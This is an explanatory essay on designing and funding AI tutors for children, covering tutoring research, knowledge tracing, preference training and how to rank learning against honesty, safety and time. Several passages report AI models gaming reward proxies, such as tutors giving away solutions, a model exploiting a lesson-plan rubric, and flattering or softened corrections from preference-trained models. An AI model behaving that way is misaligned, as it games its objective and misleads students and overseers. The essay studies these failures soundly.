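# Aligning AI tutors for children when governments or charities pay

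## What AI tutors are, who pays for them and whom they serve

An AI tutor is software, built on a language model, that teaches students through conversation. Schools have used tutoring software since the 1960s, but students have been able to talk to it about almost anything only since late 2022. Governments, school systems and charities now pay for AI tutors and give them to children. The main attraction is that human tutoring works but is hard to supply. Human tutoring programs need a lot of tutors, time and money, according to *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026).

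Suppose a thirteen-year-old has the equation 3x + 7 = 22 for homework and types "just tell me what x is". The tutor could tell her that x is 5, show her how to subtract 7 from both sides and then divide by 3, or hold back the answer and ask what she would do first to get 3x on its own.

The student wants the answer, 5, and probably wants to be done for the evening. Her teacher set the exercise for practice and would rather see a wrong attempt than a copied answer, because a wrong attempt shows what to teach again. Her father may want her to learn algebra and also to finish the worksheet without tears, and he wants to know that the conversation is safe. The company that supplies the tutor wants the school to renew, which is easier if students use the product and like it. The public body or foundation that pays sees how many students the tutor reached, what each one cost and perhaps some test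 scores a year later, but it never sees the conversation. These wants are all reasonable, but no single reply satisfies them all.

### How the older tutoring systems work

Researchers began building intelligent tutoring systems, the older kind of tutoring software, around 1970. Kulik and Fletcher's *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) lists the parts that specialists long treated as defining: a model of the subject, a model of what the student knows so far, a module that chooses teaching moves, and an interface flexible enough for the student to show her work. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (2006) describes how the software behaves in terms of two loops: an outer loop that picks the next problem, and an inner loop that runs once for each step the student takes within a problem and provides hints and feedback.

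To build the subject model, designers divide a skill into small pieces that VanLehn calls knowledge components, such as "subtract the constant from both sides". If our student enters 3x = 29, the software can match her line to a known error and point out that she added 7 instead of subtracting it. Smaller pieces let the tutor identify more specific errors. In one of VanLehn's examples, a student goes from 2.3x = 42.45 to x = 18.45, when the unrounded value is 18.4565. A system that treats the division as a single piece can only mark the line wrong. If the designers included the unrounded value and the likely rounding error, the system can tell the student to check her rounding.

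The student model holds an estimate for each component. A common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, stores the probability p that the student knows it, and allows for slips (she knows it but gets the step wrong, probability s) and lucky guesses (probability g). After a correct step the new estimate is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g].

With p = 0.4, s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, one correct step raises the estimate to 0.75, and one wrong step lowers it to about 0.08. The full method then adds a little for whatever she learned from the step. The outer loop uses these estimates to choose what comes next, such as a problem that draws on many components she has mastered and two that she hasn't.

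All this takes a lot of manual work. VanLehn estimates that a thirteen-week course with ten problems a week needs at least 130 problems, and perhaps 500 if the software is to choose among them. The systems are also rigid. VanLehn notes in *What Do Human Tutors Do?* that students can ask for help on a step but generally can't ask anything else. This may matter less than it seems, because students rarely ask other questions even when they can. Medical students working with human tutors over a typed chat asked only about 3.3 non-trivial questions an hour.

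### What a language model changes

A language-model tutor takes any question, in any subject, and nobody has to write the problems in advance. Unless developers add them, it has no model of the subject that someone can inspect and no running estimate of what the student knows. It works from the text of the conversation and any notes the developers store. The software has no separate step for deciding whether to give a hint or the answer, so that depends on which reply the model generates.

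*From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (2026) makes this complaint about single-model tutors and adds that they often give answers too early. It proposes a hybrid in which fixed rules, fed by Bayesian knowledge tracing, pick the teaching move and a language model only puts it into words. Six human experts preferred the hybrid in 91.7% of cases, but they were judging dialogues, not children's learning. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) compared a widely used language model with a neural network made for knowledge tracing, and concluded that language models alone are unlikely to match the gains of the older systems. Newer models may well track students better than that one did, but a record that a teacher can open and check would still be worth having.

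Vendors use the word "tutor" loosely. Stanford SCALE's *Homework Helper or AI Tutor?* sorts products by how much human contact the student has: a person teaches with AI help, the student works with an AI tutor while a person watches and steps in, or the student works with the software alone. There is less evidence on the second type than the first, and least on the third. General-purpose chatbots now also have tutoring settings, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode. K-12 Dive reported in 2025 that students can switch Study Mode off at any time.

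### Preference training

Preference training shapes much of how chat models respond. People, or models imitating them, compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score r such that the probability of reply A being preferred to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). They then train the chat model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour.

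That procedure measures which responses raters like when they read them, not whether students learn from them, and it can exaggerate the raters' preferences. In a hypothetical case, raters prefer "x = 5, and here is the working" to a guiding question 70% of the time, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. At the optimum, the odds of giving the answer are (7/3)^(1/β) to one, where β is the weight on the penalty. With β = 1, the model gives the answer 70% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.25, it does so about 97% of the time. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) points out that the "helpfulness" developers train for may not suit teaching, where a basic technique is to guide students without revealing the answer.

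Training can also push models towards agreeing with users. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews earlier findings that raters tend to favour replies matching the user's views, a bias the reward model can absorb and training can amplify. It adds that raters who work under the same conditions may share the same bias, so checking that they agree with one another won't remove it. The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering GPT-4o update, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

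It is less clear how strong the pull is in general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and unable to separate the effect of the reward model from that of the training algorithm. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamined three preference datasets and found that preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average. There were many ties, and the largest margins were often in cases where agreeing was the right thing to do. The bias therefore depends on who rated the replies and what they were rating. A developer can't assume that a general-purpose model will flatter students, and has even less reason to assume that it will teach them.

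### The child uses it and someone else pays

An adult who hires a Spanish tutor can notice after a month that she still can't order lunch, and stop paying. When a school gives a child an AI tutor, adults are responsible for what happens to her because she is a minor. If her teacher assigns the tutor in class, she often can't opt out, although she can stop trying. Khan Academy, the nonprofit behind the tutor Khanmigo, told K-12 Dive that in many transcripts students just type "idk".

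The student is also badly placed to judge the teaching. VanLehn describes a study of students' remarks about their own understanding, in which 85% of the remarks from those who had learned little were positive, compared with 54% from those who had learned a lot. A satisfaction survey would therefore be most misleading about the students who most need help.

The child doesn't pay for the tutor, so a supplier loses nothing directly when she learns nothing. *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (von Hippel, 2024) describes an evaluation of private tutoring that four large American school districts bought for disadvantaged students between 2008 and 2012. The districts paid $1,100 to $2,000 per eligible student. Because they paid by the student and not by the tutor, most tutors taught several children at once, and students averaged half an hour a week. Only students in Chicago gained, by about 2 percentile points.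 Those tutors were human, but a supplier that sells AI tutoring by the student licence has much the same incentive.

National governments pay for AI tutors, as England's does through its Pioneer Programme. LA School Report found some American states spending millions on Amira, a reading tutor with a cartoon avatar, and on other virtual tutors. School districts also buy tutoring services, and many launched on-demand tutoring after the pandemic. Charitable funders often pay for research as well as, or instead of, the software. Accelerate, for example, funded the study of AI tutoring that Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) report in *Access is Not Enough*.

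A government can also say what it expects of products it doesn't buy. The Department for Education's product safety standards, *Generative AI* (2026), apply to England and mainly address developers and suppliers who sell to schools and colleges. The department last updated them on 19 January 2026. They are guidance, not law, but they refer throughout to laws that already bind suppliers and schools, such as those on data protection.

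### How much tutoring usually helps

Researchers report the results of tutoring as an effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of two groups divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.3 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 62nd, a gain of 1 SD to the 84th, and a gain of 2 SD to the 98th.

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom wrote that one-to-one tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations (SD), or "two sigma", and people selling educational technology have quoted him ever since. He based the claim on the dissertations of two of his students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Von Hippel read them and found small, well-designed experiments that did produce the effect. But the children spent three weeks on probability or map-making, which were chosen because they were new to them,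 and then took a test on exactly that material. An older review of 65 tutoring studies had found average effects of 0.84 SD on narrow tests like these and 0.27 SD on broad standardised tests.

Unlike the ordinary classes, the tutored children received corrections and sat a second quiz if they scored below 80% or 90% on the first. A third group had the quizzes and corrections but no tutor, and it beat the ordinary classes by about 1.1 SD. That leaves a gain of roughly 0.9 SD for the tutoring, measured on a narrow test and achieved with specially trained tutors who replaced the classroom teacher altogether. Two sigma is therefore not a sensible procurement target.

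In 2011 VanLehn put human tutoring at 0.79 SD above no tutoring, and computer systems that give feedback on each step at 0.76. Kulik and Fletcher note an odd result in his figures, where newer systems that worked at an even finer grain reached only 0.40. They also show that the size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. In a review of college studies, intelligent tutoring systems were 0.86 SD better than no instruction and 0.37 better than conventional teaching, but 0.25 worse than human tutors.

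Results in ordinary schools have been less encouraging. Kulik and Fletcher found a median effect of 0.66 SD over 50 evaluations, but this relied heavily on tests that the evaluators had developed locally. They cite a review of 34 comparisons in school mathematics in which students using the systems finished about 0.05 SD ahead, which is almost no difference. I don't think this shows that the software can't teach.

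Kulik and Fletcher set apart four evaluations because schools had implemented the systems badly. Those evaluations also showed small effects, so some of the shortfall probably comes from how schools used the systems.

The most useful current yardstick for human tutoring comes from *Tutoring* (Loeb and Robinson, 2026), which reports average effects of 0.29 to 0.37 standard deviations (SD) across meta-analyses. The lower figure comes from a review of 96 randomised trials. An earlier version of that review, which von Hippel cites, gave 0.37 SD. Even 0.29 SD is large for education research, where most interventions produce effects of 0.1 SD or less.

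A funder who holds an AI tutor to that yardstick should account for how many students use it. Many early tutoring programs were small and nearly every assigned student turned up, so the effect of being offered tutoring was close to the effect of getting it. Loeb and Robinson warn that take-up of AI tutors is often much lower. If one student in five uses a tutor, and it adds 0.3 SD for those who do and nothing for the rest, the average gain across everyone offered it is 0.06 SD.

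## Defining learning as the goal and ranking the other aims

An effect size is only as meaningful as the test used to measure it, so a funder has to decide what students should be able to do and when. From here on, learning means what a student can do on a later test without the tutor, both on the kind of problem she practised and on new ones. This definition follows Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), who in *Learning Versus Performance* use the word only for relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer (using a skill in new settings). They use "performance" for what a teacher sees during practice. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, had already criticised trainers for assuming that whatever speeds up improvement during practice also serves these longer-term goals.

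The thirteen-year-old with 3x + 7 = 22 might sit a test two weeks later. It could include 5x − 4 = 26, which takes the same two steps, and a question about how far $25 will get her in a taxi that charges $4 plus $3 a mile. For the taxi question, she has to set up the equation herself.

Students can learn more without performing better during practice, and the reverse can also happen. In one old experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork review, some people kept studying a list of words after they could already recall all of it. Their practice scores could not rise, but they remembered more than a control group up to 28 days later. Testing only the practised topic can also miss differences in how well learning transfers to new topics. In a British classroom trial of LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) found that students corrected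 their mistakes about as well with the AI tutor as with human tutors alone, but the LearnLM group did better on the next topics.

### The Turkish high-school experiment

The best-known evidence that an AI tutor can raise practice scores and lower unaided ones comes from *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues that PNAS published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The working paper describes a study at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Nearly a thousand students, in about fifty classes from grades 9 to 11, had four 90-minute mathematics sessions covering about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic at the board, students worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.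 Practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades, and independent graders marked the papers.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only during practice. Control classes had their notes and textbook. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. Its prompt contained the problem and directions to tutor the student and follow her instructions carefully. A third group had GPT Tutor instead, which used the same model with a much longer prompt. That prompt contained the correct solution, teachers' notes on likely mistakes, and directions to ask for the student's own work first, begin with as little help as possible and never give the full solution.

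| Condition | Practice score (of 100) | Unaided exam score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

After adjusting for students' earlier grades and other factors, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations; GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and did not change exam scores.

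Wrong answers from GPT-4 don't seem to explain the loss. Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. But they found no sign that its reasoning errors on the practice problems carried over to the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic errors, which students should have been able to catch, lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did. The most likely explanation is that many students were copying its answers.

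GPT Tutor prevented the harm, but it didn't teach students anything that the exam could detect. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.11 SD to a gain of about 0.08 SD, so a large benefit is unlikely. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the instruction to withhold answers from the effects of the answer key and the teachers' notes, because GPT Tutor had all three. The exam came straight after practice and used very similar problems, so it measured unaided performance but not retention or transfer.

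GPT-4 is several generations behind the models that schools can buy now. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 and put the solution to every problem in its prompt, so it could give accurate answers. In the second experiment, adults did eleven fraction problems with or without the assistant and then three more without it. Those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three, against 77% for the others, again a loss of about 0.2 SD. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%, though they chose how to use the assistant. These were paid volunteers in a fifteen-minute session with nothing at stake, so the result is weak evidence about a school year. It suggests, however, that a more accurate model won't solve the problem by itself.

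AI without special safeguards doesn't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without an ordinary chatbot. Those with the chatbot scored higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The gain faded for students who had the AI write for them. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, reviewed 20 strong causal studies and found that students reliably did better while they had the tool, but results were mixed once they didn't. A funder therefore can't tell from practice scores whether students have learned.

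### What happens when a proxy becomes the target

School administrators already know a version of this problem as Campbell's law, after the psychologist Donald Campbell. The more decisions depend on a number, the more people distort the number and the work behind it. Goodhart's law, from economics, is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies Goodhart's law to model training. Developers can't observe what they really want, so they train on a proxy, which is faulty whenever it ranks replies differently from the true objective. The proxy may track quality well at first, but heavy optimisation then pushes the model towards replies unlike those in the data used to build the proxy, and a high score for such replies may no longer mean they are good.

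The easiest way for a tutor to maximise students' success on practice problems is to give them the answers. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small tutor model on simulated students. When they rewarded it only for whether the student could solve the problem after the conversation, it gave away the solution 89.5% of the time. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) reports that rewarding the correct final diagnosis taught a tutor for medical students to reveal it early. Even without such training, a tutor can raise only practice scores. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), a study of 148 students learning mathematical proof, found higher homework scores but no significant effect on exams.

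Next-item correctness, meaning whether the student gets the next step right, sounds closer to learning. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor partly on a prediction of it. In one dialogue, a simulated student works out the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell at $30 a half-dozen. GPT-4o gave her half of the working and asked her to recalculate the total profit, and the predicted chance of a correct reply was 59%. The trained tutor asked what $50 divided by 2 was, which raised the predicted chance to 84%. An easier question may be just what a stuck student needs, but a tutor with no other aim could keep raising its score by asking ever easier ones, so Scarlatos and colleagues also scored replies against a teaching rubric. Their study involved no real students, and they call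 for work on longer-term outcomes.

Judging a tutor by students' satisfaction can reward it for being agreeable. In *ClinTutor-R1*, a model rewarded for friendliness sometimes softened or avoided its corrections of dangerous medical reasoning. The students in Turkey, like those VanLehn describes, misjudged their own learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than the control group did. Potkalitsky, in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?*, cites a comparison of Khanmigo with Google search and with paper, in which students liked Khanmigo but learned no more from it. However, Contractor and Reyes found that enjoyment rose along with learning, so it isn't a bad sign either.

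Minutes of use are harder to dismiss, because students do need to put in time. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed ten years of data from ALEKS, a mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 26.9% over eleven quarters. They conclude that students' knowledge suffered too. Too few minutes can therefore be a warning, but a tutor built to maximise minutes could get them by chatting, drawing out its hints or drilling what the student already knows.

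A rubric based on learning theory can fail as well. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, scored lesson plans made up of five activities. Each activity involved five choices, such as how much support to give, and a plan's score was the average of how well each of its 25 choices suited the student. They then fine-tuned a model to correct the weakest plans. On those plans the score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average rating from trained educators, who rated the plans blind, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. Because each choice was scored separately, the model could get the highest average by repeating the best-scoring choices in every activity, and it learned to do so. A beginner would get the same close guidance in all five activities, although support should fade as she improves. The educators' ratings are opinions about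 plans, not results from students, but they reflect a fault that the score didn't measure.

Proxies are still useful for steering a tutor, as long as the tutor is judged by a different measure. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the quality of students' chats and their number of serious attempts to estimate what they knew and pick their next problem. They judged the system by a written exam without AI at the end of a five-month Python course. Among 770 high-school students in Taipei, those given adaptive problems scored 0.15 SD higher than those given a fixed sequence. Both groups had the same chatbot, so the gain came from the choice of problems.

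Two hypothetical tutors illustrate how much the choice of measure matters. Tutor A explains freely and soon gives the answer, while Tutor B makes students try first.

| Measure | Tutor A | Tutor B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 90% | 75% | A |
| Correct on the next step | 85% | 70% | A |
| Satisfaction (of 5) | 4.6 | 4.1 | A |
| Minutes a week | 30 | 40 | B |
| Correct on a later unaided test | 55% | 65% | B |

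B's students spend more minutes with their tutor only because they do more of the work, and a tutor that chatted for an hour would record more minutes than either. Suppose similar students with no tutor get 60% on the unaided test. B then adds five points and A takes five away, so a funder who chose on practice scores or satisfaction would pick A and pay to make students worse at mathematics.

### Three ways to combine the aims

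Funders care about honesty, safety and the child's time as well as learning, and a developer needs to know what to do when these aims conflict.

The usual method is a weighted sum, which multiplies the score for each aim by a weight and adds the results. Suppose children using tutor A score 90 in practice and 55 unaided, while children using tutor B score 75 and 65. Tutor A wins whenever practice scores get more than 40% of the weight. With equal weights, A gets 72.5 and B gets 70, so the funder buys A even though it does harm.

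Weights are also hard to interpret. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues subtracted a penalty, λ, from the tutor's reward whenever a judging model rejected a conversation as poor teaching. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 cut the share of conversations that gave away the solution from 89.5% to 25.1%, while the simulated students' improvement in solving the problems fell from 36.2 percentage points to 30.9. At λ = 0.75 the share was 10.6%, but at λ = 1 it rose again to 18.4%. Nobody could have predicted those figures from the weights. A weighted sum also allows any aim to be traded for another, so a large enough gain in learning would justify lying to a child.

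A strict ranking avoids that trade by putting, say, honesty first, then safety, then learning, and using a lower aim only to break ties. But exact ties almost never happen, so the lower aims would almost never count. A tutor that refuses every question would rank above one that teaches well but carries a one-in-a-million risk of harm, because safety comes before learning. If learning also ranked above the child's time, a gain too small to notice would justify another hour of homework every night.

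The better option is to maximise learning within limits on everything else:

maximise E[L(π)] subject to D(π) ≤ d, H(π) ≤ h and T(π) ≤ t

- π is the tutor's policy: how it responds to each student in each situation, including the effect of its prompts and filters.
- L is a student's score on an unaided test some weeks later, with new problems as well as familiar ones.
- E is the average over every student who was offered the tutor, including those who barely opened it.
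- D is the rate of dishonest replies, such as false praise or invented facts, and d is the highest rate the funder will accept.
- H is the rate of harm, such as a mishandled sign of abuse, and h is its limit. Serious kinds of harm need separate limits, so that good results on minor ones can't offset them.
- T is the time the tutor takes from a student each week, and t is the most it may take.

If both invented tutors meet the limits on dishonesty and harm, this rule selects B when t is 45 minutes. When t is 35 minutes, it excludes B, and the funder should ask for a shorter version of B before settling for A, which is worse than no tutor. The formula leaves out practice scores. It also leaves out the amount of help, which is a means to L and not a separate aim.

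A suitable set of weights can often reproduce the effect of a given set of limits, but limits have the advantage that people can discuss and check them. A minister can defend "no more than one misleading reply in a thousand" to parents, but not a weight of 0.37 on honesty. Developers can also use limits in training. *ClinTutor-R1* combines a veto on unsafe replies with softer rewards for good teaching. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried making acceptable teaching a precondition for any reward, again with λ = 1. The tutor then gave away 5.3% of solutions instead of 18.4%, but the students' improvement fell from 24.7 points to 12.6. Some of the lost improvement had probably come from copying, though results from simulated students can't show how much.

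Limits also have weaknesses. A tutor just over a limit fails even if it is practically the same as one that passes just under it. Rare harms are hard to count. If a reviewer reads 3,000 conversations and finds no serious harm, the true rate could still be about one in a thousand. Some students can also lose out even when the average looks good, so a funder may want to add a rule that no large group, such as the lowest scorers, ends up worse off than without the tutor.

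### Curiosity, confidence and wellbeing

So far the formula gives a child's curiosity, confidence and happiness no value unless they raise her test score. Many parents would reasonably object. Children spend much of their waking life on schoolwork, and that time matters in itself as well as preparing them for later. A girl who passes algebra but decides never to study mathematics again has lost something that a test a few weeks later won't measure.

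The arguments against treating these things as ends are mostly practical. They are hard to measure, and families disagree about them more than about algebra. There is also little evidence, since Fesler and colleagues found that causal studies have mostly not examined AI's effects on students' emotional and social development. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest adding students' feelings and engagement to the training reward. That would make them targets, and the easiest way for a tutor to improve a child's reported mood is to praise her.

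It is safer to set a floor for wellbeing. The funder can add the condition W(π) ≥ W₀, where W is a measure of wellbeing and W₀ is its level among similar students without the tutor. Curiosity and confidence can have their own floors. The tutor is then not rewarded for pushing survey scores above the floor, but it also can't improve students' algebra by making them miserable.

Students' behavior is often better evidence than their self-reports. Liu and colleagues measured persistence by how often people skipped problems after the assistant was taken away. In their first experiment, the skip rate was 20% for people who had used the assistant and 11% for the others, although uneven exclusions may have inflated the gap. In the second, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. To measure curiosity, a school could count how many students choose to do an optional problem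 that carries no reward or penalty. Confidence should count only when it is accurate, so a school can ask students to predict their scores before seeing them. The students who used GPT Tutor in Turkey would have done well on a confidence survey but worse on this check.

Some funders will value curiosity as highly as algebra and want more than a floor for it. They can include curiosity in L, for example by giving part of the score for a project on a question the student chose. They would then have to decide how many marks of algebra the project is worth, which brings back the problem of weights, but parents and teachers could at least see the choice and argue with it.

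## Deciding when to hint, explain or give the answer

The amount of help matters only because it changes what a student learns. A tutor that helps too much does the student's practice for her, as GPT Base probably did for many students in Turkey, but a student who gets too little help loses time and may give up. Researchers who build tutoring software call this the assistance dilemma. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026), drawing on Koedinger and Aleven (2007), explains that holding back help can lead to useful effort or to frustration, while direct help gives the student what she lacks but can make her learning shallow.

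A tutor can do more than answer or refuse. For 3x + 7 = 22, it has at least these options, from least help to most:

| Help | What the tutor might write |
|---|---|
| Question | What could you do first to get 3x on its own? |
| Hint | How could you get rid of the 7 on the left? |
| Next step | Subtract 7 from both sides, which gives 3x = 15. |
| Worked example | A full solution to a different problem, 4x + 9 = 33 |
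| Full solution | Subtract 7, then divide by 3, so x = 5. |

No single kind of help is right for every student. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) describe a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which tutors taught young children to put a puzzle together. Children learned most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give the child just enough information to continue. Wood and Middleton called the result "disastrous" when three tutors showed the child the whole assembly and asked the child to repeat it.

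### Hints and how students misuse them

Many older tutors give hints in a fixed order, from general to specific. The last one, called the bottom-out hint, tells the student exactly what to enter. A student who needs only a little help can stop after the first hint, provided she reads it. *Help abuse*, from the American learning research centre LearnLab, describes students who click through the hints too fast to read any before the last. It cites a 2006 study by Aleven and colleagues in which students misused hints on 36% of their actions in one unit of a geometry tutor, or 14% if a burst of rapid requests counts as one action. Students typically studied the last hint for a while before following it, so some may have been using it as a worked example.

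Some students game the system, for example by clicking through hints or entering 1, 2, 3, 4 until the software accepts an answer. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports that 10% to 40% of students do this at least some of the time, depending on the software.

In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) studied how gaming the tutor relates to learning by watching 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, during a two-period lesson on scatterplots. They observed one student at a time for 20 seconds. Students gamed the tutor 3% of the time and chatted about other things 11% of the time. Yet gaming had a correlation of −0.38 with scores on the test afterwards, while the correlation for chatting was −0.19 and could be due to chance.

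The eight students who gamed most scored 44% on that test, while the 53 students whom the observers never saw gaming scored 78%. But those eight had also known much less beforehand. Twenty-four non-gamers who had started just as low scored 68%, and with so few students, the remaining gap could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Students probably do learn somewhat less when they game. Gaming is also a sign that a student is struggling with the material, and Baker and colleagues thought helplessness, or caring more about performance than about learning, explained gaming better than boredom with the subject did.

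A student using a language-model tutor can keep typing "idk" and get a little more of the solution each time. The designers of Cognitive Tutors, a widely used family of older systems, added a delay before the final hint, which gives the answer. The delay stops students from clicking rapidly through the hints, but they can wait without thinking about the problem. It is better to require students to write something before they get the next hint, such as a guess at the next line or a few words about what is confusing.

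### Students who practise without learning

Some students keep practising without making progress. Beck and Gong called this wheel-spinning, after a car stuck in mud, and defined it as ten opportunities to practise a skill without mastering it. Wan and Beck use the same definition in *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning*. Beck and Gong counted each student's work on each skill as one case, and found wheel-spinning in 31% of cases in a Cognitive Tutor and 38% in ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform.

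Wan and Beck looked for a cause of wheel-spinning in nearly a year of ASSISTments data. Students with the weakest grasp of a skill's prerequisites spun their wheels 50% of the time, compared with 10% for those with the strongest. A student who doesn't understand equivalent fractions will have trouble adding 1/3 and 1/4, however good the hints about adding are. But missing prerequisites may not fully explain the difference, because students' scores on two other randomly chosen skills predicted wheel-spinning about as well. These students may have been weak in mathematics generally.

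Either way, an eleventh problem of the same kind is a poor use of a child's evening. Cognitive Tutors limit the number of problems in each section, often to 25, then move the student on and alert her teacher. This saves her time, but she still lacks the skill, and the next section may need it. The tutor should first go back to the prerequisites, and if that fails, a person should take over.

### Estimating what the student knows

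To choose between a hint and an example, a tutor needs some idea of what the student already knows. Bayesian knowledge tracing, the method that many older tutors use, revises its estimate p after each answer, allowing for slips (s) and lucky guesses (g). After a wrong answer, the new estimate is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)].

The method then raises the estimate, whether her answer was right or wrong, because she may have learned the skill from the problem itself. If t is the chance that a student who didn't know the skill has now picked it up, the estimate rises from p to p + (1 − p)t.

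Suppose our thirteen-year-old is practising "subtract the constant from both sides", with the same values as before (p = 0.40, s = 0.10, g = 0.20) and t = 0.15. Allowing for learning raises the estimate of her mastery from 0.75 to 0.79 after a right answer, and from 0.08 to 0.22 after a wrong one.

Now suppose that she doesn't know the skill and copies the step from a bottom-out hint, twice, without thinking about it. What happens to the estimate depends on how the developer records a copied step:

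| How the software treats a copied step | After one | After two |
|---|---|---|
| As a right answer | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| As a wrong answer | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| As no evidence, but a chance to learn | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| As no evidence and no learning | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Developers often treat an estimate of 0.95 as mastery, so under the first rule two copied steps are enough to move her on. The estimate then implies an 87% chance that she will get the next such step right alone. If she has learned nothing and the starting estimate of 0.40 was fair, the real chance is 48%. The second rule marks down a student who read the hint carefully and understood it, and may keep her practising something she can already do. It is safer to treat the copied step as no evidence either way and give her a fresh problem without help.

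The software can do that only when it knows about the copying. If she gets the step from another chatbot, her answer looks like any other right answer. If half of the students who lack the skill do this, the share of that group who get the step right rises from 20% to 60%, and a right answer should then raise the estimate from 0.40 to only 0.50. Developers could raise g to allow for copying, but the estimate would then also respond more slowly to honest students. A tutor that relies on the conversation alone has the same weakness, because pasted working can look like understanding. Schools can reduce these errors by having students do some problems in class, where a teacher can see them work.

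### Worked examples and productive failure

Beginners often learn more when they are shown solutions than when they have to solve problems from the start. According to *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma*, many studies have shown that worked examples help students, particularly those who know little about the topic. A beginner facing an unfamiliar problem uses most of her attention searching for something to try, whereas an example lets her concentrate on why each step works. As she gains skill, the example repeats what she already knows, and she learns more from solving problems herself. Researchers call this change the expertise-reversal effect.

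The advantage of worked examples depends on what they are compared with. Much of the early evidence compared them with solving problems alone. Three studies instead compared alternating worked examples and tutored problems with tutored problems only. The students given examples didn't learn more, but they learned about as much in less time. The expertise-reversal effect doesn't always appear either. A later comparison of several kinds of support found that examples saved time and effort, but found no sign that beginners gained more from them than stronger students did. So a good interactive tutor that withholds examples may slow beginners down more than it reduces their learning, which still matters, especially when the extra time is taken from a child's evening.

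Research on productive failure seems to support letting students try a problem before explaining how to solve it. Manu Kapur, who studies how people learn, gives students problems that need a method nobody has taught them, and most of them don't find it. A teacher then explains the method, building on what they tried. In several of his classroom experiments, these students did about as well on routine problems as students whose teacher had explained first, and better on questions about concepts and on new kinds of problem. This work doesn't support a tutor that asks one guiding question after another and never explains, because in Kapur's design the teacher always explains the method.

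A calculation with invented numbers combines the two lines of research. Suppose a student has a 0.15 chance of learning the skill from studying an example, 0.20 from a successful attempt and 0.05 from a failed one. An attempt is better only if she succeeds more than two times in three. At p = 0.40 she succeeds 48% of the time, so an attempt gives her about a 0.12 chance of learning and the example is better. At p = 0.79 she succeeds 75% of the time, so an attempt gives her about a 0.16 chance and is the better choice. But if a good explanation after a failed attempt raises her chance of learning from 0.05 to 0.18, trying first is better at any level of skill, though it takes more time.

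Nobody knows these three numbers for a given child and topic, and they probably differ between learning a procedure and understanding a concept. A developer should therefore test how much students learn after a failed attempt, with and without an explanation, before deciding how long the tutor should withhold help.

### England's rules on answers and offloading

England's Department for Education set a default in January 2026, when it added standards on cognitive development to its guidance. The education secretary explained the reasoning in *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, saying that AI "must encourage, not spoon feed". New government proposals that cover AI tutoring tools, reported in November in Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026), may change the rules again.

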